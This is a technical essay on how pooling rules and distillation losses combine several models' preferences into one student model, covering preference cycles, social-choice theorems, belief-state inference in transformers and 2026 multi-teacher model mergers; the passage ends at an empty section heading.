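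When a question has only two answers, x and y, the log pool averages the members' log-odds:

log( P(x) / P(y) ) = Σ_i β_i log( P_i(x) / P_i(y) )

This has a useful consequence for members that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption in preference learning according to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A Bradley–Terry agent has one score u for each option and picks x over y with probability

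e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y))

A Bradley–Terry agent gives each option x a score u(x), and its log-odds of preferring x to y are u(x) − u(y). Averaging the log-odds of several such agents gives the difference between the two options' average scores, so the log pool is itself a Bradley–Terry agent and its preferences cannot be cyclic.

The table gives the probability that the group in the running example, with equal weights, picks A over B. By symmetry, B over C and C over A have the same probability, so any value above 0.5 means the group's preferences form a cycle.

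| How each member answers | Majority vote | Linear pool | Log pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the project it ranks higher | 1 | 0.667 | undefined |
| Picks the project it ranks higher 90 per cent of the time | 1 | 0.633 | 0.675 |
| Bradley–Terry with scores 2, 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.527 | 0.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with scores 10, 5 and 0 | 1 | 0.662 | 0.5 |

Majority vote turns a two-to-one split into a certainty, so it keeps the preference cycle at full strength and discards all information about the minority. The linear pool keeps both the split and the cycle, although the cycle is weak when the members are unsure. The log pool removes the cycle completely for Bradley–Terry members, but it is undefined when members that always choose the same answer disagree, because each answer then has probability zero under at least one member.

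In the second row, the log pool produces a slightly stronger cycle than the linear pool, even though each member ranks the projects consistently. A Bradley–Terry agent that prefers A to B at odds of 9 to 1, and B to C at 9 to 1, must prefer A to C at 81 to 1. These members prefer A to C at only 9 to 1, so no set of scores fits them and the averaging argument fails. Before relying on a log pool for coherence, an engineer should therefore check that each member's log-odds add up in this way, since a transitive ranking doesn't guarantee it.

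All three rules work on one question at a time. If model 1's preferred answer differs between formal memos and casual chat, the log pool's log-odds shift by a third of the shift in model 1's log-odds, and the linear pool's probability shifts by a third of the shift in model 1's probability. Under majority vote, the group's answer stays the same unless model 1 has the deciding vote, in which case it flips.

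A log pool also gives more influence to members with more extreme probabilities. Suppose model 1 has scores of 10, 5 and 0 while the others keep 2, 1 and 0. The group now picks A over B with a probability of 0.79 and has model 1's ranking, although all three weights are equal. The formula gives the same result whether model 1 has stronger preferences about the projects or its training only left it with more extreme probabilities.

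### How a loss function can choose the pool

An engineer can end up with a pooling rule without having picked one. The usual distillation loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the student's probabilities q. Suppose that the engineer skips pooling, computes this loss against each member separately and adds up the results:

Σ_i β_i CE(P_i, q) = CE( Σ_i β_i P_i , q )

Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so adding the members' distillation losses is the same as training on the linear pool. Shuffling the members' sampled answers into one dataset is also equivalent, apart from sampling noise.

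Reversing the direction of the divergence gives the log pool. Lee and colleagues prove that the linear pool is the distribution Q that minimizes the weighted sum of D(P_i ‖ Q), while the log pool minimizes the weighted sum of D(Q ‖ P_i). The second sum becomes large if Q gives much probability to an answer to which any member assigns almost none, which is why one member can veto an answer. An engineer can still train toward the log pool with the ordinary loss by computing the pooled probabilities first and using them as the target.

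Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation*, recommend training on a pooled target rather than on the sum of the members' losses, arguing that the student then avoids conflicting pressures. They show that the pooled loss is never larger than the sum. For the linear pool, though, the two losses differ only by the members' average divergence from their own pool, which does not depend on the student. The gradients are therefore identical, and pooling does not remove the conflict from the target.

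They state the inequality for every pooling rule that meets their axioms, but they prove it only for the linear pool, and the inequality fails for log pools. For example, two members might each give probability 0.9 to their own favourite answer, 0.1 to the same third answer, and almost nothing to the other's favourite. The log pool then puts nearly all of its probability on the third answer, which neither member ranks first. A student that matches the linear pool diverges from the log pool by about 2.3 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), but from the two members by only 0.62 nats on average.

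### A student with one score for each option

The form of the student matters as much as the target. A language model that reads "A or B?" sees both options at once, and it can learn a separate probability for every pair. Trained on the linear pool of three firm members, such a student reaches the lowest possible loss by giving each majority answer a probability of 2/3. It has then learned the cycle, at a loss of

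−(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) ≈ 0.637 nats per comparison

Now suppose the student must read each option by itself and give it one score, as a reward model does when it rates a chatbot's responses. Its choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as its win rates in the data. Project A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 with C, a total of 1. Equal scores predict 1/2 for each, which also adds up to 1, and the same holds for B and C. Because the loss is convex, equal scores are the only best fit, whatever their shared value. The loss is then log 2, or 0.693 nats, the same as for a coin toss.

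In this example, requiring coherence raises the loss by about 0.057 nats per comparison. A single utility function represents the one-score student's preferences, so they contain no cycle, but the student is indifferent among three projects that every member ranks strictly. Both students saw the same data, so the one-score student's coherence comes entirely from its form.

A student of intermediate flexibility might or might not learn a preference cycle, because doing so reduces the loss so little. If one comparison in forty belongs to such a cycle, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.0014 nats, and a network with limited capacity may reduce its loss more by learning something else. With a majority-vote target, learning the cycle reduces the loss about twelve times as much, because the flexible student can reach a loss of zero on those comparisons while the one-score student still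 does no better than 0.693.

The indifference also depends on how often each pair appears in the training set. Suppose the set contains twice as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair. The one-score student then ranks A first, C second and B last, although no member has this ranking. It picks A over B 57 per cent of the time, and A over C and C over B 53 per cent of the time each. The members, their weights and their answers are unchanged, so a student's seemingly firm ranking can come solely from how often each question appeared.

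### Reward learning as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse the general case. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the feedback but is not available to the learning model, such as which person gave an answer or whether that person was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. When an engineer trains on pooled answers from a group of models, the identity of the model that gave each answer is hidden context.

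They prove that a Bradley–Terry learner then ranks the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally likely pairs, a learner that can give any score to any option, and a loss with a small penalty on large scores. As above, each option's total of predicted wins, plus a small term from the penalty, equals its total of observed wins at the optimum. That sum grows with the option's score, so an option with more wins gets a higher score. Doubling the comparisons of A with B breaks the assumption that pairs are equally likely, which is why the student in that example did not end up with a three-way tie.

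A Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose that three of five members rank the projects A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A would win a majority vote against either of the others, with 60 per cent each time. But B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70 per cent, so the Borda count ranks B first. A one-score student would choose B over A about 58 per cent of the time. If the engineer left project C out of the training set, the student would choose A over B 60 per cent of the time.

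Siththaranjan and colleagues compare this with least-squares regression on numerical utilities instead of comparisons. The regression converges to the average utility, which is closer to what most people mean by a compromise. If members always choose the option they prefer, their comparisons look the same whether they slightly prefer A or would be ruined by B, so a large majority with weak preferences can outweigh a small group with a lot at stake. The paper's example is a chatbot for college applicants that learns to say less about grants for low-income students, because most of its users are well off.

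"Distributional Preference Learning" proposes training the model to predict a distribution of scores for each option, so that a wide distribution marks an option on which the hidden contexts disagree. On a dataset that mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without labels showing which goal applied. Penalising wide distributions also made the model much less likely to favour jailbroken responses. A student trained this way would still have to turn each distribution into a single choice, but an evaluator could see where the group's members had disagreed.

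### What any pooling rule must give up

Several theorems limit what any formula can do, so a better formula does not remove these trade-offs. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from the early 1950s, concerns rules that combine the members' rankings of three or more options into one ranking, possibly with ties. Arrow required a rule to accept every combination of rankings, to rank x above y whenever all members do, and to rank x and y based only on how the members rank those two. With a finite number of members, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, where one particular member's strict preferences always become the group's.

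The three models in the running example show why. Suppose a rule ranks B above C because models 1 and 2 do, even though model 3 prefers C. If the rule also ranks A above C, it follows model 1 against the other two, since only model 1 prefers A to C. If it doesn't, it ranks C at least as high as A, and therefore B above A, which only model 2 prefers. Either way, model 1 or model 2 alone determines the group's ranking of two options against the other two models. The last condition makes this hold for all rankings in which the models split the same way on those two options, and the full proof extends it to every pair of options.

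The pools avoid Arrow's theorem by dropping different requirements. Majority vote on pairs may not produce a single ranking, and the linear pool outputs probabilities instead of a ranking. The one-score student violates the condition that the choice between two options depends only on the members' preferences between those two, since removing C reversed its choice between A and B. The log pool of Bradley–Terry members uses the strength of preferences, which a list of rankings doesn't contain.

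In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a more constructive result for groups that have strengths of preference. He assumed that every member and the group itself satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that all of them evaluate the same lotteries with the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Because of the indifference condition, the group's expected utility for a lottery depends only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages the members' expected utilities and the group's with the same weights, so the formula relating them must be linear.

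For Bradley–Terry members, the log pool is a sum of this form, with each β_i as a weight. The theorem does not determine the weights. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the running example, equal weights give all three projects the same total. Weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.05 to A, 1.10 to B and 0.85 to C. The pooled ranking is then B, A, C, which no member holds, although model 1 has the largest weight and puts A first. A coherent student trained on this target would learn this new ranking without anyone having made a mistake.

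Harsanyi's result depends on everyone using the same probabilities. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that when two expected-utility agents differ in both beliefs and utilities, there is generally no other expected-utility agent who respects all of their shared strict preferences. Philippe Mongin extended the problem in 1995 to larger groups in Savage's framework. He showed that when beliefs and utilities vary enough, the best possible result is a dictatorship, in which the group's preferences are those of one member.

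Preferences are hard to combine when agents agree on a choice for opposite reasons. Suppose a gamble funds project A if it rains and project B if it stays dry, and the alternative is to fund project C for certain. Model 1 gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 0 and 0.7 and puts the chance of rain at 90 per cent. Model 2 gives them utilities of 0, 1 and 0.7 and puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent. Both value the gamble at 0.9 and take it. A group that averages their beliefs and utilities separately puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent, gives A and B utilities of 0.5 each, and values the gamble at 0.5. It therefore chooses C, although both models prefer the gamble.

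A student trained on the models' pooled answers fails in another way. The two models split evenly on A against C, B against C and A against B, so the student learns to be indifferent between all three projects. An expected-utility agent with those preferences would also be indifferent between the gamble and C, whatever it believed about rain. But both models prefer the gamble, so the student learns to take it every time. An evaluator who tests only plain outcomes would miss this inconsistency. One way around the theorem is to let the models' weights shift over time as their predictions come true or fail, but then the group no longer has a fixed utility function.

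### Geometric averaging and the independence axiom

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, draws a different lesson and rejects one of the axioms that Harsanyi imposed on the group. In what he calls geometric rationality, a group evaluates a lottery L by taking each member's expected utility and then forming the weighted geometric mean across members:

V(L) = Π_i ( E_L[U_i] )^β_i

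The utilities lie between 0 and some maximum, so an option that gives any member a utility of 0 has a product of 0, the lowest possible value. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the running example, each project is worst for one member and so has a value of 0. Drawing lots between the three gives every member an expected utility of 1, so the draw has a value of 1. The group strictly prefers the draw to each project in it, which no expected-utility agent does.

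Garrabrant's main example is a couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston. However, Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California. He would like moving there far more than moving to Boston, and Alice likes the two about equally. They agree to move to California if the offer comes and otherwise to Atlanta, since Bob already does well in most possible futures.

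Suppose Alice's utilities are 0.6 for Atlanta and 0.3 for each of the other cities, and Bob's are 0.2 for Atlanta, 0.5 for Boston and 1 for California. The product of their utilities is 0.12 for Atlanta and 0.15 for Boston, so maximizing the product selects Boston in a direct choice. If both plans instead include an 80 per cent chance of California, the product of their expected utilities is 0.30 when the remaining 20 per cent is for Atlanta and 0.27 when it is for Boston. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the choice, which violates the independence axiom.

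Unlike the Allais paradox, Garrabrant's objection to the independence axiom is about fairness between the parts of an agent, so it applies more directly to a student distilled from several models.

One objection is that the couple can be exploited. Once the job offer falls through, only Atlanta and Boston remain, and they prefer Boston in a direct choice, so someone could charge them a fee to switch. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse to pay, because they made a fair agreement when California was still possible and would keep to it after learning that California was ruled out.

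A stronger reply is that an ordinary utility function can represent the same behaviour if the outcomes include more detail. "Atlanta after losing the California job" and "Atlanta with no such job on offer" would be separate outcomes, and the couple can rank the first above Boston and the second below it without violating any axiom. A practical objection is that the couple does better to choose the city with the highest total and have Bob compensate Alice, if he can.

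The second reply seems right about representation. But the more detailed utility function doesn't help an evaluator much, because the student's choice between two cities would still depend on options it no longer has. The student will choose Boston over Atlanta when tested on the two cities in isolation, but Atlanta when tested after a story about a lost job. The definition of coherence used here requires the same choice across contexts, so that student is incoherent about the cities themselves.

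### When a log pool can leave every member better off

Geometric averaging should not be confused with the log pool. The log pool averages the logarithms of the members' probabilities, while Garrabrant's rule averages the logarithms of their expected utilities. Lee and colleagues connect probabilities and utilities in another way, by treating a member's log-probability for an outcome as its utility for that outcome. A member that often chooses an outcome thereby counts as wanting it. On this definition, a member's gain from joining the group is

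Δ_i = E_P[ log P_i ] − E_{P_i}[ log P_i ]

where P is the pooled distribution. The gain is positive if the group produces outcomes that member i finds likely more often than member i does by itself.

Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool of members with different distributions can never make some members better off without making another worse off. An average of several distributions is more spread out than its members are on average, so it gives too much probability to outcomes that are unlikely under some member's distribution.

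With only two outcomes, two members cannot both gain from a log pool either. The pooled probability always lies between the members' own. If the members favour opposite outcomes, the pool moves each towards the outcome it likes less, so both lose. If they favour the same outcome, the more confident member loses. For example, members that give an outcome 0.9 and 0.6 pool to 0.79, so the first loses 0.25 and the second gains 0.08. Most tests of preferences use questions with exactly two answers, and on any single such question the log pool of two disagreeing members cannot benefit both.

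With three or more outcomes, a log pool can benefit every member. Suppose two members each give outcome X a probability of 0.7. One gives 0.299 to Y and 0.001 to Z, and the other reverses those two values. With equal weights, the log pool gives X about 0.953 and the others about 0.024 each, and both members gain about 0.09. The pool concentrates on X because each member gives almost no probability to the other's second choice, which keeps both Y and Z low in the pool.

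The members of the running example have much less in common. If we turn their scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities for the three projects, the equally weighted pool gives each project 1/3, and every member loses about 0.58. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no set of positive weights makes every member gain. They show that a pool that benefits every member still does so after small changes to the pooled distribution. But if a member is itself a log pool of two components, it can gain from joining while one of its components loses.

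Another theorem covers the case where an engineer raises the weight of one component but requires the pooled distribution to stay almost the same. To cancel the change, the engineer must either take weight from similar components or add weight to components that pull the other way. Lee and colleagues use this to model the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a model to have one persona can make the opposite persona easier to bring out. They present it as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found such components in a real network. The theorem applies to a distillation only if the engineer wants the group's output to stay the same after reweighting, which is not usually the goal.

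The framework's weak point is its welfare measure. A member always scores best when the group picks that member's most likely outcome every time, so a member that deliberately varies its choices would count as better off if it stopped. The theorems also cover only one distribution at a time, so even a pool that benefits every member could be inconsistent across questions. For distillation, they are mainly useful for identifying groups with something in common before training, and computing Δ_i for each member requires only the members' probabilities.

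### A student trained on simulated citizens' votes

In the experiment closest to the case of disagreeing members, Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model to match the votes of a simulated citizen assembly. They built 12,746 questions from pairs of 373 outcomes. For each question they sampled six citizen profiles from United States census data, with age, occupation, income and other details, and assigned each profile to one of the two main parties at random. Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct voted as each of the six citizens. The training target was the share of votes for each answer, which is a linear pool of six equally weighted voters.

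The student was a smaller Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mazeika and colleagues trained it on 10,196 of the questions with the cross-entropy loss and a second loss that kept its internal activations on ordinary text close to their original values. On the remaining 2,550 questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. They also report that its political bias visibly decreased.

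The held-out questions used new pairs, and the whole question set covers less than a fifth of the 69,378 possible pairs of the 373 outcomes. The student therefore had to infer many answers from what it had learned about the same outcomes in other pairs. This is some evidence that it had learned something like a value for each outcome, which would favour coherence.

The disagreement in the assembly was probably mild, though. If 60 per cent of citizens preferred the first outcome in a pair, six random citizens would give it a majority 54 per cent of the time, tie 28 per cent and vote the other way 18 per cent. Even a perfect student would then agree with only about 75 per cent of the votes that were not ties. At a 70–30 split, it would agree with about 91 per cent. The 90.6 per cent agreement therefore suggests that most of the questions were fairly lopsided, either because the citizens shared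 most preferences or because one model was playing all of them.

The six profiles also changed with every question, so the assembly had no fixed members whose rankings the student could have copied or reconciled. The scoring used the majority's answer, so it did not check whether the student had learned the size of the majority, such as 4–2. Mazeika and colleagues report no cycle rate or utility fit for either the assembly or the trained student, so it is unclear whether the student was more coherent than the votes it learned from.

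After training, the share of the student's free-form answers that matched its highest-utility outcome fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. The paper describes this as mostly preserved, but the score dropped by nearly a fifth and was already far below the 60 per cent of the largest models. Perhaps the training changed the student's answers to paired questions more than its answers to open ones, which would make it less unified than before. An experimenter could check by scoring the trained student's open answers against the original model's utilities. If they matched about as often as the original model's answers did, the new preferences would have reached only the format used in training.

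## Copying members that act over many steps or on different inputs

The pooling rules so far produce a target for one question at a time. A model that writes a long answer or carries out a task makes many choices in a row, so a group also needs a rule for how its members share an episode, meaning one whole conversation or task. The group can draw one member at random at the start to make every choice, average the members' probabilities at every step, or route inputs, which means sending every input of a given type to the same member.

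With the same weights, drawing a member at random and averaging the members give the same probabilities for the first choice of an episode. From the second choice on, the two methods' probabilities differ, and so do the students that copy them.

### Matching a random draw with one policy

Game theorists have names for these two kinds of randomness. A player uses a mixed strategy if it picks a complete plan at random before the game starts, and a behavioural strategy if it randomises separately at each decision. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that the two are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, which never forgets what it has seen and done. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives a version in which every mixed strategy of such a player has a behavioural strategy that reaches each possible ending with the same probability, whatever the other players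 do.

A group that draws one member at random per episode plays a mixed strategy. A student that computes its next-action probabilities from the full history plays a behavioural strategy. A flexible enough student network can therefore match the group's distribution of behaviour exactly without drawing a member.

The copy follows from Bayes' rule. Let β_i be the chance that the group draws member i, and let π_i(a | h) be the probability that member i takes action a after history h. The probability of a whole history under member i is the product of the member's action probabilities and the probabilities of everything that came from outside, such as a user's replies. The outside factors depend only on the history, so they are the same for every member and cancel. The probability that member i is the one acting is then

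w_i(h) = β_i Π_t π_i(a_t | h_t) / Σ_j β_j Π_t π_j(a_t | h_t)

where the products run over the actions taken so far. The student's policy is the members' average under these weights:

π(a | h) = Σ_i w_i(h) π_i(a | h)

To check that this matches the group, let S_t be Σ_j β_j Π π_j over the first t actions, with S_0 = 1. This is the group's probability for those actions, leaving out the factors from outside. The student's probability for action t is S_t / S_{t−1}, so the product of its probabilities over an episode is the last S, which is the group's probability for the whole episode. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) has a proof of the same form for games in which players may be unaware of some moves. It constructs a behavioural strategy, then shows that it is equivalent to the mixed one.

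Suppose two members repeatedly choose between left and right, and the group draws each member with probability 1/2. Member 1 chooses left with probability 0.9 and member 2 with probability 0.1.

| Choices so far | Weight on member 1 | Next choice is left, copy of the random draw | Next choice is left, average at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
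| Left, left | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The copy makes ten identical choices in a row in about 35 per cent of episodes, compared with 0.2 per cent for a student that averages at every step.

A student without memory can't always reproduce the group's behavior. If one member always chooses left and the other always chooses right, the group produces left-left half the time and right-right the other half. A student that forgets its first choice can produce both sequences only if it has some chance of choosing left and some chance of choosing right at each step, and it would then sometimes produce left-right as well. The same problem occurs in the textbook's example of a game without perfect recall, and *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves that perfect recall is necessary in general. A language model can read its whole conversation,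 up to the length of its context window, so it has something close to perfect recall within a conversation but usually no memory of earlier ones.

### What the copy does to preferences

Suppose each model in the running example gives the answer that fits its ranking 90 per cent of the time. If an evaluator asks all three questions in one conversation, a student that faithfully copies the random draw produces a cycle 9 per cent of the time, the same rate as a single noisy member. A student that averages at every step produces one 30 per cent of the time.

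The student gets its lower rate by inferring which member it is imitating. At the start, it prefers B to C with probability 0.63. If it has just chosen A over B, that probability falls to 0.52, because the choice makes it unlikely that the student is imitating model 2, one of the two members that prefer B to C. The student's preferences therefore depend on its earlier answers, and an evaluator who starts a new conversation for every question will miss this dependence.

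The weights on the members shift quickly only when the members behave differently. If two members make a given choice with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the odds on the true member reach 10 to 1 after two or three choices on average. With 0.6 and 0.4, this takes about 30. Habits of style also count as evidence. If one member opens 20 per cent of its answers with "Certainly" and another opens 2 per cent that way, seeing the word once shifts the odds tenfold towards the first. A student could therefore adopt a member's politics because of how that member opens its answers.

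Whether a student learns any of this depends on the training procedure. If each member writes whole transcripts and the student learns to predict every next token in a shuffled collection of them, the student with the lowest loss updates the weight it gives each member as a transcript unfolds. If the engineer instead trains the student on the members' average at every token, those weights stay fixed. The two procedures are equivalent for one-token answers, which is why they looked interchangeable for single questions.

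In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and a teacher scores it token by token. If the engineer picks the teacher at random for each text, the weights also stay fixed. Because the student wrote it, the text contains no clue about which teacher will score it. The student therefore faces the same mixture of teachers at every token, and its best response is a pool with constant weights.

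### Belief states inside transformers

Next-token training strongly rewards a network for inferring the source of its text. Suppose a student trains on text from the two members in the left-right example and is then tested on text by member 1. A student that always predicts 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693 nats per choice. One that updates its weights on the two members as it reads has the same loss on the first choice and 0.471 on the second, and its loss approaches 0.325, the lowest possible value, as the text gets longer.

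*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) studies the general case, in which one randomly drawn source produces each whole training sequence. The distribution of sequences is then a weighted sum over sources, as it is for a group that draws one member per episode. When the sources were many coins with different biases, the gap between the loss and its eventual floor shrank as a power law in context length.

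A falling loss shows that a network adapts to its source, but not how. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues looked for the inference inside the network. They trained a transformer only to predict the next token from a hidden Markov model, a process that emits tokens while it moves between states an observer cannot see. An ideal observer assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates these probabilities, together called a belief state, after every token. For one process, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear map from the network's final activations closely recovered that fractal. The match was closer when the loss was lower.

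The random draw is a special case of a hidden Markov model in which the hidden state is the member's identity and never changes. The weights w_i(h) are the model's belief state. If the finding carries over, a researcher should be able to read those weights from the activations of a student trained on the members' transcripts.

Later work suggests the finding is general. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, and in transformers attention builds it by moving information between positions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies text that depends on five independent hidden sources. Representing one joint belief about all five would take 242 dimensions, while representing five separate beliefs takes 10, and the trained network converged on 10.

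Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, studied agents that respond to each other, rather than passive sources. They trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simple automata, each of which took the other's output as its input. The network kept a separate belief about each automaton, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The researchers then replaced the belief about one automaton with the belief from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to what an ideal observer with the new belief would predict, so the network was using these beliefs, not just storing them. The intervention did not work for every process they tried.

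Both automata were present in every sequence in that experiment, whereas in a group that draws one member to act, that member writes the whole transcript. Tracking each agent's state, as the network did, is also different from identifying which agent is acting. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process of two streams can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, whether or not two agents produced it. A researcher who finds agent-like parts inside a student therefore cannot conclude from this alone that they correspond to the group's members.

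All of these networks learned from small artificial processes. For language models, the corresponding idea is that a model infers the author or persona behind a text and continues as that author would. Lee and colleagues start from this idea, treating each author in the training data as an agent with its own distribution over next tokens, and the language model as an approximation of all of them. They assume this without testing it. Their analysis covers one moment in a text, so it doesn't cover how the balance between authors changes as the text grows.

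Distillation allows a cleaner test than ordinary pretraining because the experimenter has every member and can calculate w_i(h) for any transcript. The experimenter could place a few of model 1's answers before a new question and check whether the student's choice probabilities move to the predicted values. If the student has learned constant weights, these probabilities won't change.

### Shifting priorities towards accurate predictions

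The members of a group may also make different predictions, and there is an argument that a shared agent should then change its priorities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people who build a machine to act for both of them. They have different utility functions and beliefs, and each knows the other's beliefs. They look for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.

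In his example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20, and none at 0. Neither cares about colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see the cake as red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting the cake.

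No machine that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can give both of them 27. With equal weights it always splits the cake, since 20 beats the average of 30 and 0, and with weights that are unequal enough it always favours the same person. Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal machine must instead choose the action that maximises

Σ_j w_j · P_j(observations so far | actions so far) · E_j[U_j]

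where E_j is person j's own expectation, given what has happened. If the cake looks red, Alice's utility counts for 0.9 and Bob's for 0.1. Giving Alice all of it is then worth 27 and splitting it 20, so the machine gives it to Alice. In effect, the two have made a bet, and the machine settles it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that the result extends to more than two people and assume, as Kuhn's theorem does, that the agent remembers everything. When everybody has the same beliefs, the weights never move and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

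Both formulas multiply a starting weight by a series of probabilities, but the probabilities come from different places.

| | Copy of a random draw | Critch's optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | The chance that the group draws the member | The priority that the principals agreed on |
| Evidence that moves the weight | The agent's own actions | The agent's observations |
| What cancels | The outside world's replies | The agent's action probabilities |
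| What the weight multiplies | The member's action probabilities | The principal's expected utility |
| Effect of shared beliefs | Weights still move if the members act differently | Weights stay fixed |

If the group in the cake example randomly draws Alice or Bob and lets the winner take the cake, each expects 15, which is less than from an even split and much less than from the bet.

Ordinary distillation does not produce Critch's agent, because the loss never uses the members' predictions about the world. Distillation comes close if each member writes both sides of its transcripts, including the replies it expects from users and tools, and the student is trained to predict every token. The student will then weight each member by the probability that member gives to the replies so far, as well as to the student's own outputs. It will therefore lean towards members whose expectations come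 true, as well as towards those whose style it has been using. However, it will still imitate the members and not weigh up their utilities.

### Whether shifting counts as incoherence

There is a good case that Critch's agent is coherent, because he shows that its policy is optimal for a single agent with one set of beliefs and one utility function. That agent faces an imagined problem in which a hidden coin toss settles both how the world works and whose utility is the right one to pursue. When it sees a red cake, it updates its beliefs about the coin and acts on them, and it sticks to its plan throughout. Critch calls the coin a fiction and says many would regard the mixture of "is" and "ought" as a type error. The agent also fails the stricter standard that its ranking of outcomes must stay the same across contexts, because the cake's colour, which neither person cares about, changes its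 preference over who should have it. This failure seems mild, because both people would have chosen the policy in advance.

A student that copies the random draw has less justification for changing its preferences, because the options stay the same between choices and no principal gains from the shift. It prefers different things only because of what it happened to say earlier.

Whether a trader can exploit this depends on how long the student's memory lasts. Suppose that the three members always follow their rankings and that a trader tries the money pump, offering C for A, then B for C, then A for B. If all three offers come in one conversation, the student behaves as one member throughout. The trader never completes a round, because model 2 refuses the third swap and the other two models refuse sooner. If the trader opens a new conversation for every offer, the student accepts each one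 with probability 2/3, and a full round takes 4.5 conversations on average. A developer who lets such a student manage a task longer than one conversation should give it a memory that lasts for the whole task.

An evaluator can distinguish the two kinds of shift by varying the history. Changing the student's observations while keeping its earlier answers the same tests for a shift like the one in Critch's agent, and changing only its earlier answers tests for imitation of a member.

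### Routing by task in 2026

Developers who merged several models in 2026 mostly used on-policy distillation with several specialist teachers, rather than random draws or averages. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites reports by DeepSeek and NVIDIA, among others, as examples of this method in frontier models. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), developers usually send each prompt to the teacher for its domain and have that teacher score the student's whole response.

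The rule for routing examples to teachers can be simple. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes four teachers trained from one base model, for code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Each training example inherits a label from its source dataset, and the label determines which teacher is used. *Micius-Flash* (2026) does the same with task categories. Training the specialists separately avoids competing updates from other domains, although conflicts can return when a single student learns from all of them.

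If the members have different goals, perfect routing trains the student to answer like model 1 in memos and like model 2 in chats. The type of input determines which model to copy, so the student doesn't have to choose at random or infer it. Specialists that share a base model and differ mainly in skill disagree less. For example, a maths model and a coding model may rarely give opposite answers to questions that both can answer well.

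The most informative merger so far combines teachers that differ in behavior as well as skill. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two experts, one trained for reasoning and tool use, and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Beam, the merged model, wrote eight responses to each prompt, and Reflection randomly chose one of the experts to score each response, with probabilities that depended on the type of task.

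| Type of task | Chance that the agentic expert scores the response |
|---|---|
| Science, mathematics, coding, terminal use, search | 1 |
| Tool use, mixed datasets | 0.6 |
| Instruction following, long documents | 0.5 |
| Conversation, knowing what it doesn't know, model identity, safety | 0 |

The methods in the middle rows train something other than a random draw of one member per episode, though they resemble it. Reflection's loss is the reverse divergence D(student ‖ teacher), with the teacher drawn independently of what the student writes, so by Lee and colleagues' result on pooling, its minimum is a log pool of the two experts with constant weights. A firm refusal by either expert is therefore almost a veto on mixed tool-use tasks. Suppose the agentic expert would take an action with probability 0.9 and the alignment expert with probability 0.2. The target probability is then 0.68.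 If the alignment expert's probability is 0.001 instead, the target drops to 0.19, whereas a linear pool would give 0.54.

Before this stage, Reflection trained the student on ordinary demonstrations and responses from the two experts. Such data does reward inferring the author. The finished model could contain some of each behaviour, and the report has no test that separates them.

The merged model successfully combined the experts' skills. On one long-document benchmark, the agentic expert scored 66.3, the alignment expert 78.0 and the merged model 78.7, well above the experts' average. The merged model matched or beat the agentic expert on most of the coding benchmarks, but on DeepSWE it scored 40.2 to the agentic expert's 43.4. These tests have right answers, so a merged model that follows whichever expert is correct will look unified.

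### Inputs between two domains

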